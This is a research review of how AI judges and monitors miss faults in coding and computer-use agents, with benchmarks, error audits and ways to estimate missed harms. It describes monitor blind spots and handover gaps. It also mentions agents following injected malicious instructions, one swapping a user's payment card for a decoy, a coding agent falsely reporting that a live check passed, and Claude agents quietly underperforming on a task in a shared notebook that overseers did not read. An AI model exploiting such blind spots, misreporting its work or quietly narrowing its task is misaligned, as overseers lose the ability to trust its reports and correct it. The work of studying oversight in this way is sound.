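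## Where errors arise when AI systems select evidence for a judge

Researchers who study AI judges can do something that accident investigators can't. They can plant a known fault, keep a copy of everything the judge received, and check afterwards whether the evidence of the fault was in it. This lets them count the errors at each step. The roles are close to those in remote medicine and engineering:

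| Role | Remote medicine and engineering | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherer who chooses what to examine | Referring doctor | Retrieval agent that picks files or messages |
| Gatherer who records the evidence | Scanner operator or site crew | Investigating agent that opens files and runs tests |
| Gatherer who condenses it | Inspector writing a report | Log summariser |
| Judge | Radiologist or reviewing engineer | Judge model or person |

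In AI review, one model may fill several of these roles, and a judge may pick some of its own evidence.

### Three tests of an AI judge

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench, which tests whether a model can spot decisions by a coding agent that the user would want to know about. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

- *SpecGAP* uses a program and the document that specifies it. Sun and colleagues deleted about five requirements from each document, 484 in all. The judge has to notice where the program makes a choice that the document no longer settles. For example, a missing rule on how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of AI models.
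- *SilentSwap* leaves the document alone but changes the program's behaviour in five places. The program still passes its existing tests, and the judge has to find the changes.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The judge reads the record up to just before the objection and has to name the decision that the agent should have checked with the user, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

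The planted faults in SilentSwap are the most clear-cut. Sun and colleagues wrote a test for each change, which had to fail when the change was present and pass when it was absent, even with the other four changes in place. The right answers in the other two parts depend more on opinion, although pairs of human reviewers agreed on at least 92% of the items in every part.

Each judge worked under two conditions. In the baseline condition for SpecGAP and SilentSwap, it received the document and a list of files, and could search the code and read it in blocks of up to 400 lines. In the other condition, a program called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph organised the code as follows:

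1. The program splits the code into small pieces and notes where each one came from.
2. It groups the pieces that produce one result, such as a condition, a calculation and the value returned.
3. It links functions that call each other or pass data to each other.
4. It ranks the files by how well they match the document.
5. The judge picks up to six files at a time. The program then shows the functions in them that match the document, along with any functions directly linked to these.

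The program uses no language model, and the judge sees the original code rather than a description of it. For FeedbackTrace, the program groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, while the baseline shows the whole record in chronological order.

### What organising the evidence changed

Sun and colleagues tested eight models and gave each one nine scores per condition. The organised evidence raised 67 of the 72 scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. The averages across the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1, were:

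| Test | Locating the evidence, baseline | Locating the evidence, organised | Identifying the problem, baseline | Identifying the problem, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In the two code tests, the judges improved more at finding the right code than at saying what was wrong with it. Part of the difference in SilentSwap may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for identifying the problem unless the judge fully explains at least four of the five changes.

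Rearranging the same evidence might help a judge with limited attention, though it would not help an ideal one. FeedbackTrace is the best test of this, because the judge had almost the entire record in both conditions. The organised version still raised 22 of the 24 scores. Sun and colleagues also compared records by length for three of the models. With the baseline version, these judges cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest third of records and 42% of the longest third. Organising the longest records raised the latter figure by 11 percentage points.

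In the code tests, the benefit depended on using the document to guide the selection. Sun and colleagues removed this guidance but kept the rest of the method, so the selection was made without reference to the question. The same three models then located the evidence less well on both tests than in the baseline condition, where the judge searched for itself.

Organising the evidence helped judges distinguish cases with something to disclose from those without, rather than just making them readier to raise an alarm. In a further experiment, three models each judged 50 cases of each kind for each part of AgentMonBench. Organising the evidence increased correct alarms in all nine comparisons and reduced false ones in eight. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still raised an alarm in 84% of the FeedbackTrace cases that had nothing to disclose.

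Sun and colleagues also tried the method in five case studies, in which a coding agent reviewed its own research. In one, the agent working without the review reported that a live check of an online service had passed. With the review, it found that the program had only reused a saved response and never contacted the service. They ran each case only once with the review and once without. The review also told the agent what kinds of problem to look for, so the organised evidence may not explain all of the difference.

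### Where the judges lost the problems

Sun and colleagues then audited the failures of three models that had used the organised evidence. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A failure was a collection error if the judge never selected the necessary file, a handover error if the judge selected the file but the program didn't show the relevant lines, and a judgment error if the judge had the lines and still failed.

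Kimi K3, a Chinese model, missed 258 of the 484 deleted requirements in SpecGAP. In 31 cases it hadn't selected the file, which leaves 453 collected. In another 31 the relevant content wasn't shown, which leaves 422. It misjudged 196 of those and got 226 right. In terms of the detection chain:

453/484 × 422/453 × 226/422 = 0.936 × 0.932 × 0.536 = 0.467

If Kimi K3 had judged everything it saw correctly, it would have found 87% of the missing requirements instead of 47%. If it had seen all the evidence but judged it no better than before, it would have found only about 54%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

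| Test and judge | Found | With perfect judging | With perfect gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP, GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 86% | 29% |
| SpecGAP, Kimi K3 | 47% | 87% | 54% |
| SpecGAP, GLM-5.3 | 44% | 85% | 51% |
| SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 90% | 62% |
| SilentSwap, Kimi K3 | 72% | 93% | 78% |
| SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 | 78% | 93% | 83% |

The SilentSwap figures cover only whether the judge located each change, not whether it understood it.

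Better judging would help more than better gathering in every row, but by less for the stronger judges. Collection and handover errors caused 19% of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures on SpecGAP and 31% of GLM-5.3's on SilentSwap. As judges improve, gathering will cause a growing share of the remaining errors unless it improves too.

In FeedbackTrace, all the failures were judgment errors, 55 to 59 per model. This was almost inevitable, because the judge received nearly the whole record and Sun and colleagues kept only sessions that contained the evidence.

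The split between the steps is less certain than these counts suggest. AI graders decided what counted as a failure in SpecGAP, and a second grader gave Kimi K3 265 failures instead of 258. The judges also had instructions to report only omissions that could matter, so a judge that noticed a gap but thought it unimportant would be marked as having made a judgment error. All eight models ran with extended reasoning off or set to low, and they might have judged better with more reasoning.

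Assigning each failure to its earliest step also hides some later errors, because a judge that never opened a file might have misread it anyway. The estimate for perfect gathering allows for this by assuming the judge would have done as well on the missing evidence as on the rest, but the missing evidence could have been harder to interpret. The audit also covered only failures, so the figure of 422 assumes that Kimi K3 had the relevant evidence in view for all its correct answers.

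The biggest caveat for AI oversight is that no weaker model selected or summarised the evidence for the judge. The judge chose the files, a fixed program chose the excerpts, and the judge read the original code. A summariser can introduce further errors by misstating what it read or leaving out the one odd detail, so the 13% of evidence that Kimi K3 never saw does not estimate how much a summarising pipeline would lose.

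### Judges who cannot read the source

Earlier experiments deliberately withheld most of the source from the judge. In 2020, the research organisation Ought reported a test of factored cognition in which each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants could expose some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

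In debate experiments, two gatherers with opposite aims choose the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters could read the story and argued for different answers, using quotations that software checked against the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. A debater who left out a passage that hurt its case risked having the opponent quote it.

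A single adviser faces no such opponent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Khan and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Stronger advisers were more persuasive, which made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, and also found that the judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser of this kind.

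These experiments mostly measured whether the judge picked the right answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that far fewer studies check whether a judge who rejects a flawed answer has found the flaw. A judge who rejects it for the wrong reason may accept a similar answer next time.

### When people expect the AI system to be right

Judges have good reason to be suspicious of an adviser who is wrong half the time. But people who oversee a working AI system usually expect it to be right, which can make them too willing to accept its mistakes. In the 2025 experiments on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult two-choice questions. They could talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

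Reading both arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A clear benefit on the model's mistakes could be hard to see in overall accuracy. If accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and didn't change on the others, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points. But reading a good argument for the wrong answer could also lead people to doubt the model when it was right.

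In a second experiment, participants read long answers from the model and could check them online. One group also had the model's guidance on checking. Both groups became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. The participants both gathered and judged the evidence, so they may have searched for pages that supported the model (a collection error) or given too much weight to the support they found (a judgment error). The radiologists who saw signs of bronchiolitis in normal X-rays after reading a false history had a similar problem, though they did not choose their own evidence.

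Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to answer correctly if they had more than one exchange with the model, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the original benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy helps less as models' knowledge surpasses that of the people checking them.

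### When the judge sees only the final reply

Some AI judges read only the user's request and the agent's final reply, which takes less computation than reading the whole record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk to test what such a judge misses. A scripted agent handled each case correctly, and software then inserted a single fault into a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was entitled to it. The judge, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, assessed 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

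Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software running the same model, the range fell to 20% to 26%, though the judge read the same text. Anyone who looked only at the share of faults flagged would have thought the judge had become much worse.

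Mohammadi also varied what the judge had to look for. The scores below are the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged, for faults that left the reply unchanged:

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge had to see the steps to detect any of these faults, and it also needed the right instruction to detect all of them. Similarly, radiologists had evidence of an unusual artery but did not mention it until the request included a question about it.

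Even with every step in view, the judge often made judgment errors by accepting false statements in the reply. In 50 runs, the software added one of four invented sentences to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge that checked every step flagged one of the sentences all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

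The perfect score on planted faults probably overstates how well this judge would do in practice. When a language model ran the desk in place of the script, automatic checks found problems in 13 of 60 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which also changed the reply. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the other 47. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the other 47. With so few faulty runs, it is unclear which judge did better.

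### How much of the record to show at once

Showing a judge more of an agent's actions at once may help it see how they fit together but may also make it overlook details. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with plans the agent had not yet carried out. The judge reviewed one to eight planned actions, the last of which was either correct or faulty. The two versions were otherwise identical, so a different type of error could not explain a change in the score.

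For the main judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the results on retail customer-service tasks were:

| Actions reviewed at once | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.04 |

The judge rejected almost everything when reviews covered eight actions, so longer reviews seem to catch more faults. All six judges tested, including much stronger models, did best when reviewing one or two actions, both on the retail tasks and on tasks that involved several apps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.95 when reviewing one retail action and zero when reviewing eight.

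On the retail tasks, judges rejected sound plans mainly because evidence was missing, not because the reviews were long. The agent hadn't carried out the earlier actions in the plan, so the judge couldn't see their results. For example, it might have to approve a refund without seeing the result of the order search before it. When Han and colleagues supplied these results, the main judge's rejection of sound eight-action plans fell from 94% to 29%, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Adding irrelevant text made no difference. On the app tasks, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, so something else also made longer reviews harder. The retail figures for sound plans are rough because there were only 31 such plans.

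Showing a judge too little can also cause errors. A judge that reviews finished work can have the results of every action, unless the pipeline cuts them to save space. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to fit a long trajectory into a fixed number of characters. The software compacts tool outputs, removes repeated information and gives each step a share of the remaining space. It is meant to keep any evidence relevant to a failure, but it has to apply a rule for what is relevant before the judge has read the case. For instance, removing a repeated error message could hide that the agent's attempted fix changed nothing.

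### What developers report about systems in use

Few developers have published tests of the summarising systems they use. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) reports a test of Anthropic's system for summarising interactions in which Claude operated a computer. Each summary reduced up to several hundred thousand tokens to a few hundred. Anthropic staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals and rated 96% of the sample accurate enough and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor flaws.

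These are good results for the first round of summaries, but they don't measure how often a summary of a *harmful* interaction leaves out the harm. If 1% of interactions are harmful and the summariser leaves out the harm in half of them, 99.5% of all summaries could still be complete.

Reviewers first read a report that combined many of these summaries, usually for a single user. They looked at the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation, so they could catch a report that wrongly suggested one but not a report that missed one. Sumers and colleagues say that the reports were highly reliable in practice. They also say that they compared the system's harm ratings with the reviewers' judgments, but they give no figures for either.

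Developers also test monitoring systems by planting transcripts of harmful behaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often they reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If a monitor flagged 90% of the planted transcripts and the filters kept 70% of those, reviewers would see only 63% of the planted transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees noticed only the obvious cases.

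Some failures are found only when someone reads the original record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes a project in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided only to polish existing methods, and wrote its decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The researchers mostly monitored the project through automated scores, the data sets and summaries, all of which looked normal. Three days later, somebody wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. This was a handover error, because the agents had recorded the evidence openly but it was missing from what the researchers usually read.

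The same commentary describes a much longer collection error. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to detect biological risks did not run on 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Claude. Someone had used a setting that turned off blocking for internal tests, but it also turned off the classifier's labels. Reviewers therefore had no flagged conversations to read, just as if none had been dangerous. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could later scan them with another model. Staff read 62 that the scan marked as high-risk and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

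## Remedies tested on AI judges and how to measure what is still missed

When an AI agent causes harm, the evidence may be in its trajectory, the environment state, or both. A judge that reads only one can miss harm however carefully it reads. Examining both is an obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on who examines them and how the verdicts are combined.

### Separate judges for the trajectory and the environment

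*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared three judges that used the same model and the same definitions of harm. The first read the trajectory, including the agent's final message. The second could not see the trajectory but had read-only tools for inspecting the environment's state. The third had both.

The judges reviewed three sets of agent runs. Two sets, one of file tasks and one of web browser tasks, came from a collection of simulated attacks, and a separate checker with access that the judges lacked established whether harm had occurred. The third set, OS-Harm, has 150 runs on an ordinary desktop computer, which people had labelled as harmful or harmless. The two judges with a single source caught these harms:

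| Who caught the harm | File tasks | Browser tasks | OS-Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| State judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Trajectory judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| All harms | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |

Flagging a run when either judge reported harm caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge alone and 78% for the state judge alone. These totals depend heavily on the mix of tasks. In the browser, the state judge caught 95% of harms and the trajectory judge caught 23%, but on OS-Harm the trajectory judge caught slightly more, 67% compared with 64%.

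The two judges missed different kinds of harm. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed only that the agent had written a card, but the state judge could detect that the user's card was gone. In one file task, the agent deleted documents, and the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed because it had no copy of the files from before the run. Some OS-Harm agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page but changed nothing, so only the trajectory showed the harm. The trajectory also contains the agent's account of its work, which can bias a judge by making a harmful action look routine or authorised.

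The extra detections came with more false alarms. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge flagged 6 and the state judge flagged 14. Five runs were flagged by both, so counting a flag from either judge gave 15 false alarms (17%). If only 100 of 10,000 runs were harmful and the OS-Harm rates held, adding the state judge would catch about 10 more harmful runs and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, since people labelled the OS-Harm runs from the trajectory and may have marked as harmless some runs whose damage showed only in the state.

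A developer could avoid many of the false alarms by having a person review the cases where the judges disagree. On OS-Harm, they disagreed about 24 of 147 runs, 14 of which were harmful. If a person judged all 24 correctly, the review would still catch 47 of the 61 harms, but with 5 false alarms instead of 15. The other 14 harms, which both judges missed, would still be missed, as a cracked steam generator tube is when both analysts pass it.

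### Why one judge with both sources did not match two

The judge with both sources caught fewer harms than the other two judges did as a pair, counting a harm as caught if either one flagged it, even though it had all the evidence that they had between them. On OS-Harm, it caught 42 of the 61 harms (69%) and raised 14 false alarms, while the pair caught 47 (77%) and raised 15. In each of the other two sets, it caught one harm fewer than the pair.

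Setia and colleagues think the judge with both sources did worse because it stopped investigating too soon. On the OS-Harm runs, this judge already had an account of what had happened, and it checked the evidence an average of 7.4 times, compared with 18.5 for the state judge, although both had the same budget. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the same model reported no harm when it also had the trajectory.

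However, a judge that makes fewer checks isn't necessarily worse, because the trajectory may already contain some of the information that the state judge has to look for. The judge with both sources caught three more of the harms in OS-Harm than the state judge, with the same number of false alarms. According to the paper's summary, the judge with both sources missed more harms than the state judge, but this was true only in the browser, where it missed two and the state judge missed one.

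Flagging a case when either of two judges reports harm also gives the review two chances to notice a problem. A fairer comparison would run the judge with both sources twice and flag a case if either run reported harm. That would cost about as much as running the two separate judges, but Setia and colleagues ran each judge only once per case. The gap was smaller when they repeated part of the OS-Harm test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The separate judges together caught 25 of 30 harms, with 8 false alarms in 43 harmless runs, while the judge with both sources caught 23, with 6 false alarms.

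The evidence therefore supports inspecting the environment as well as the trajectory more strongly than it supports using two judges to do so. Even the evidence for inspecting the environment is limited to 270 runs, with a single agent model in each set. The state judge also gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser runs, so a developer would need another way to clear those.

The state judge cost about $0.036 per OS-Harm run with a DeepSeek model and $0.51 with GPT-4.1. The judge with both sources cost $0.021 and $0.27. At those prices, using the state judge to inspect 1.5 million episodes, the number in Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training, would cost about $54,000 with the DeepSeek model or $760,000 with GPT-4.1. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of test tasks, then turning the harms it finds into cheap automatic checks. They don't recommend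 it for continuous monitoring.

### Judges that look for their own evidence

The state judge is what You and colleagues call an agent-as-a-judge. Such a judge carries out checks, such as opening a file, rerunning a program or looking up a source, and uses the results to reach its verdict. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, and others choose each check based on the last result and decide when they have enough evidence. By doing part of the gatherer's job, the judge can correct some collection errors that a judge with a fixed packet of material would miss.

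Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested AI judges that could use tools to look for evidence. The judges assessed 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they could inspect the environment, restored to the state in which the agent had left it. Judges with tools scored 0.72 on average, 0.13 higher than judges without them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. The ability to look for evidence therefore helped the judges but did not make them reliable.

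Tools help less when the judge already has what it needs. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks where the judge chooses the better of two finished answers. On one benchmark, the best agentic judge scored 84% and the best ordinary one 74%, but the other four agentic judges did worse than all three ordinary ones. On another, the best ordinary judge beat the best agentic one by one point. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools. It also can't show how well a judge finds missing evidence, because little is missing from a pair of finished answers.

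Looking for evidence takes time, especially when each check depends on the result of the last. That can be too slow for a system that must stop an agent before its next action. The cost also varies widely with the task. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a cost of $2.97 for code review with Claude Opus 5, whose first five findings covered 71.9% of known bugs. This may still be good value compared with human review. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites an early agentic judge that cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2 and agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, versus about 70% for a simpler AI judge.

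These judges can also make new kinds of error, such as checking the wrong claim or misreading a tool's output, and the files they open may contain instructions written to manipulate them. You et al. also describe *upstream lock-in*, in which a mistake at an early step, such as extracting the wrong passage, limits every later judgment. A judge can avoid this only by returning to the original record, and it may have no reason to do so unless it has a separate list of the available files.

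### How often different models make the same mistakes

Another remedy is to have a second gatherer examine the case without seeing the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same problems. Suppose the first gatherer misses 10% of problems and the second misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.5%. If the first also misses every problem the second misses, together they miss 5%, the same as the second gatherer alone.

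Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With miss rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, both checkers miss 2.5% of problems. The less accurate checker then catches half of the problems the other misses, compared with 90% if the misses were unrelated.

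Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 models that judged whether claims were true, using classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. A second model disagreed with the better model on only about 40% of the better model's mistakes. Choosing models from different families made little difference. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because the correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest depends on how accurate each model is, so a more accurate second checker may help more than a less similar one.

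All the models in that experiment received the same claims and had no evidence to gather. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested something closer to having a second party gather evidence. Eight AI agents each searched for the security flaw in 265 code changes from real projects such as Firefox. The agents had the whole codebase but no description of the flaw, and they got credit only if they explained its cause.

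The best agent found 78.1% of the flaws and missed 58. The other seven agents caught 35 of those, leaving 23 that no agent found. That is a substantial gain, but far less than independent searches would give. The top four agents each found about three in four flaws, so if their misses had been unrelated, those four alone would have missed only about one flaw.

In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Most of these look like judgment errors, so sending another agent to collect the same file would not fix them unless that agent also understood it better.

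Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In *PROBE* (2026), the chance that another model found a known bug was 5% if GPT-5.6 Luna had missed it in all nine runs and 87% if Luna had found it every time. Large groups can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A calculation from those correlations gave only 2.3%.

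A gatherer that works by a different method may be more useful than another language model. *Symbolic execution* works out mathematically which inputs would make a program behave in a given way. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a symbolic execution tool found 221 bugs in web applications after an AI agent had prepared the programs for it. The same AI model found 1,824 bugs by searching directly, so the tool would have been a poor replacement for it. But the model missed about 70 of the tool's 221 bugs, mostly ones that only unusual inputs trigger.

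### Votes, vetoes and counting the overlap

Correlated errors also make agreement among judges less reassuring. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the actual panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on one test, which gives 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of ten judges provides 3.5 effective votes.

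*SynthAVE* (2026) provides stronger support for using different model families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the correlation between judges was lower across families (0.34) than within them (0.53), and the panel did better than any single judge. Adding a model from another family therefore seems to help more than adding another prompt for the same model, although the judges are still far from independent.

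The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they could outvote the ones that were right. A majority vote in an oversight system can discard the only correct warning in the same way. Flagging a case whenever any judge objects keeps that warning, but each added judge brings more false alarms.

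Letting a second judge replace the first one's decision is riskier than letting it raise a flag. Ali (2026) tested this with two small open models in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*. When the reviewer could overrule freely, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones. Ali then accepted a change only if the reviewer showed that the original decision broke a rule and the replacement didn't, and a program could confirm this from the data. This protected all the correct decisions but blocked some improvements. Larger models may overrule correct decisions less often, but requiring checkable evidence would be sensible for them too.

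Shared errors also undermine a popular way of estimating how many problems remain. In *capture-recapture*, two inspectors search separately and the overlap between their findings indicates how thorough they were. If they mostly found the same defects, few should be left. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long applied the method to inspections, and gives a standard formula:

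estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The two inspectors find n₁ and n₂ defects, m of which both find. On OS-Harm, Setia and colleagues' trajectory judge caught 41 harms and their state judge caught 39, with 33 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 48 harms. The judges found 47 between them, so this implies they missed about one, but they actually missed 14. The formula assumes the two searches are independent and all the harms are equally easy to find, but many of these harms were easy for both judges and many others were hard for both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to gaps in agent logs, but all its data are synthetic, and real logs could have the same problem if one failure affects several of them.

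### Testing the gatherer and the judge together

A developer can find out where a pipeline loses problems by varying the gatherer and the judge separately. Setia and colleagues mainly varied the evidence, and Kohli varied the judges. Neither experiment can show whether a better judge would help when the reports come from a weak gatherer.

A crossed experiment would run the same cases through every combination of a weak or strong gatherer and a weak or strong judge. It would also let each judge work with full access to the trajectory and the environment. The shares of planted problems that each combination detected might look like this (the figures are invented):

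| What the judge receives | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak gatherer's report | 50% | 57% |
| Strong gatherer's report | 60% | 78% |
| Full access | 56% | 86% |

In this example, replacing the weak judge with the strong one raises detection by 7 points if the gatherer is weak and 18 if it is strong. A developer who tested the strong judge only with full access would measure 86% detection, but it would detect only 57% of problems when working from the weak gatherer's reports. The 29-point gap is due to the weak gatherer. The 14% that the strong judge misses with full access are judgment errors or problems that left no evidence. The weak judge does slightly worse with full access than with a strong gatherer's report, as a judge with limited attention might.

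Developers who use an older model to summarise transcripts for a newer one are in the top right cell of this table. They could run the experiment with fairly little effort, because they already have the transcripts and both models.

To measure what a judge misses, researchers need correct answers from outside the pipeline. They can plant problems or, like Setia and colleagues, use a checker with access that neither the gatherer nor the judge has. A model that reads only the same report as the judge can't supply these answers, because it lacks the same information. Researchers should also save the state of the environment before and after each run so that the checker can recognise deletions.

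To measure false alarms, each case with a problem needs a matching case without it. Yang and colleagues paired every flawed code change with a repaired version. The judge should also have to explain the problem, because in their results an agent often looked at the right file but described the wrong fault.

With 200 planted problems, a measured detection rate of 78% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Using the same problems in every combination makes the comparisons more precise. The researchers should keep each report the gatherer sends so they can trace every miss to a step, as Sun and colleagues did with AgentMonBench. But the test covers only problems that somebody thought to plant, and real agents may cause harm in other ways.

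### Re-gathering a random sample of cleared cases

A developer can estimate how many real problems the review misses by gathering the evidence again from the start for a random sample of the cases it cleared. The second gatherer should examine the original files and environment without seeing the first report, because rereading that report would test only the judge, not the evidence gathering.

Suppose a developer rechecks 300 cleared cases and finds no missed problem. If a share p of all cleared cases contained one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of cleared cases contain a missed problem. A single miss among the 300 would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 rechecks without a miss.

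The calculation assumes that the recheck finds every problem in the sample. If it finds only 70%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%. If it finds only 40%, roughly the share of the better model's mistakes that a second model exposed in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, the limit rises to 2.5%. The developer can estimate the share of problems that the recheck finds by adding planted problems that the first review missed to the sample. Using planted problems that the first review caught would make the recheck look too reliable, because those are probably easier for any model to find.

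A review may miss a large share of the problems even when fewer than 1% of the runs it clears contain one. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 runs contain a problem. The review flags about 560 runs and clears the other 9,440, including 35 with a problem. It misses more than a third of the problems, although only 0.37% of the cleared runs contain one. A random sample of 300 cleared runs would include none of the missed problems about a third of the time. The developer would need to recheck about 800 cleared runs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

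If some kinds of case are riskier, such as runs in which the agent could send data outside the company, the developer can sample more of them and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate. The choice must still be random within each group, and the agent and first gatherer must not be able to predict it. With Setia and colleagues' state judge, 300 rechecks would cost about $11 using the DeepSeek model or $150 using GPT-4.1. Having people do some of the rechecks would cost far more, but people would be less likely to repeat a model's mistakes.

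### How AI review differs from hospitals and engineering

Many of these tests are hard to run on patients or bridges. A hospital can't repeat last night's scan, because the patient's condition has changed or the patient has gone home, and a bridge owner would have to send another inspector with a lift. But an AI developer can save the whole trajectory and a copy of the environment, then restore both months later so that a different judge can review the same case, often for less than a dollar.

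AI judges also allow cleaner experiments. Researchers studying radiologists often couldn't separate the effect of extra information from that of practice. A developer can avoid this by starting the same model afresh for each reading, with no memory of the case. Developers can also plant a problem in a copy of an agent's run, which would be unethical to do to a patient.

These advantages depend on deciding in advance to keep the evidence. Logs record only what someone set them up to record, and an agent that can edit them can remove evidence. The developer may also be unable to copy or restore some effects, such as an email that the agent sent to an outside server.

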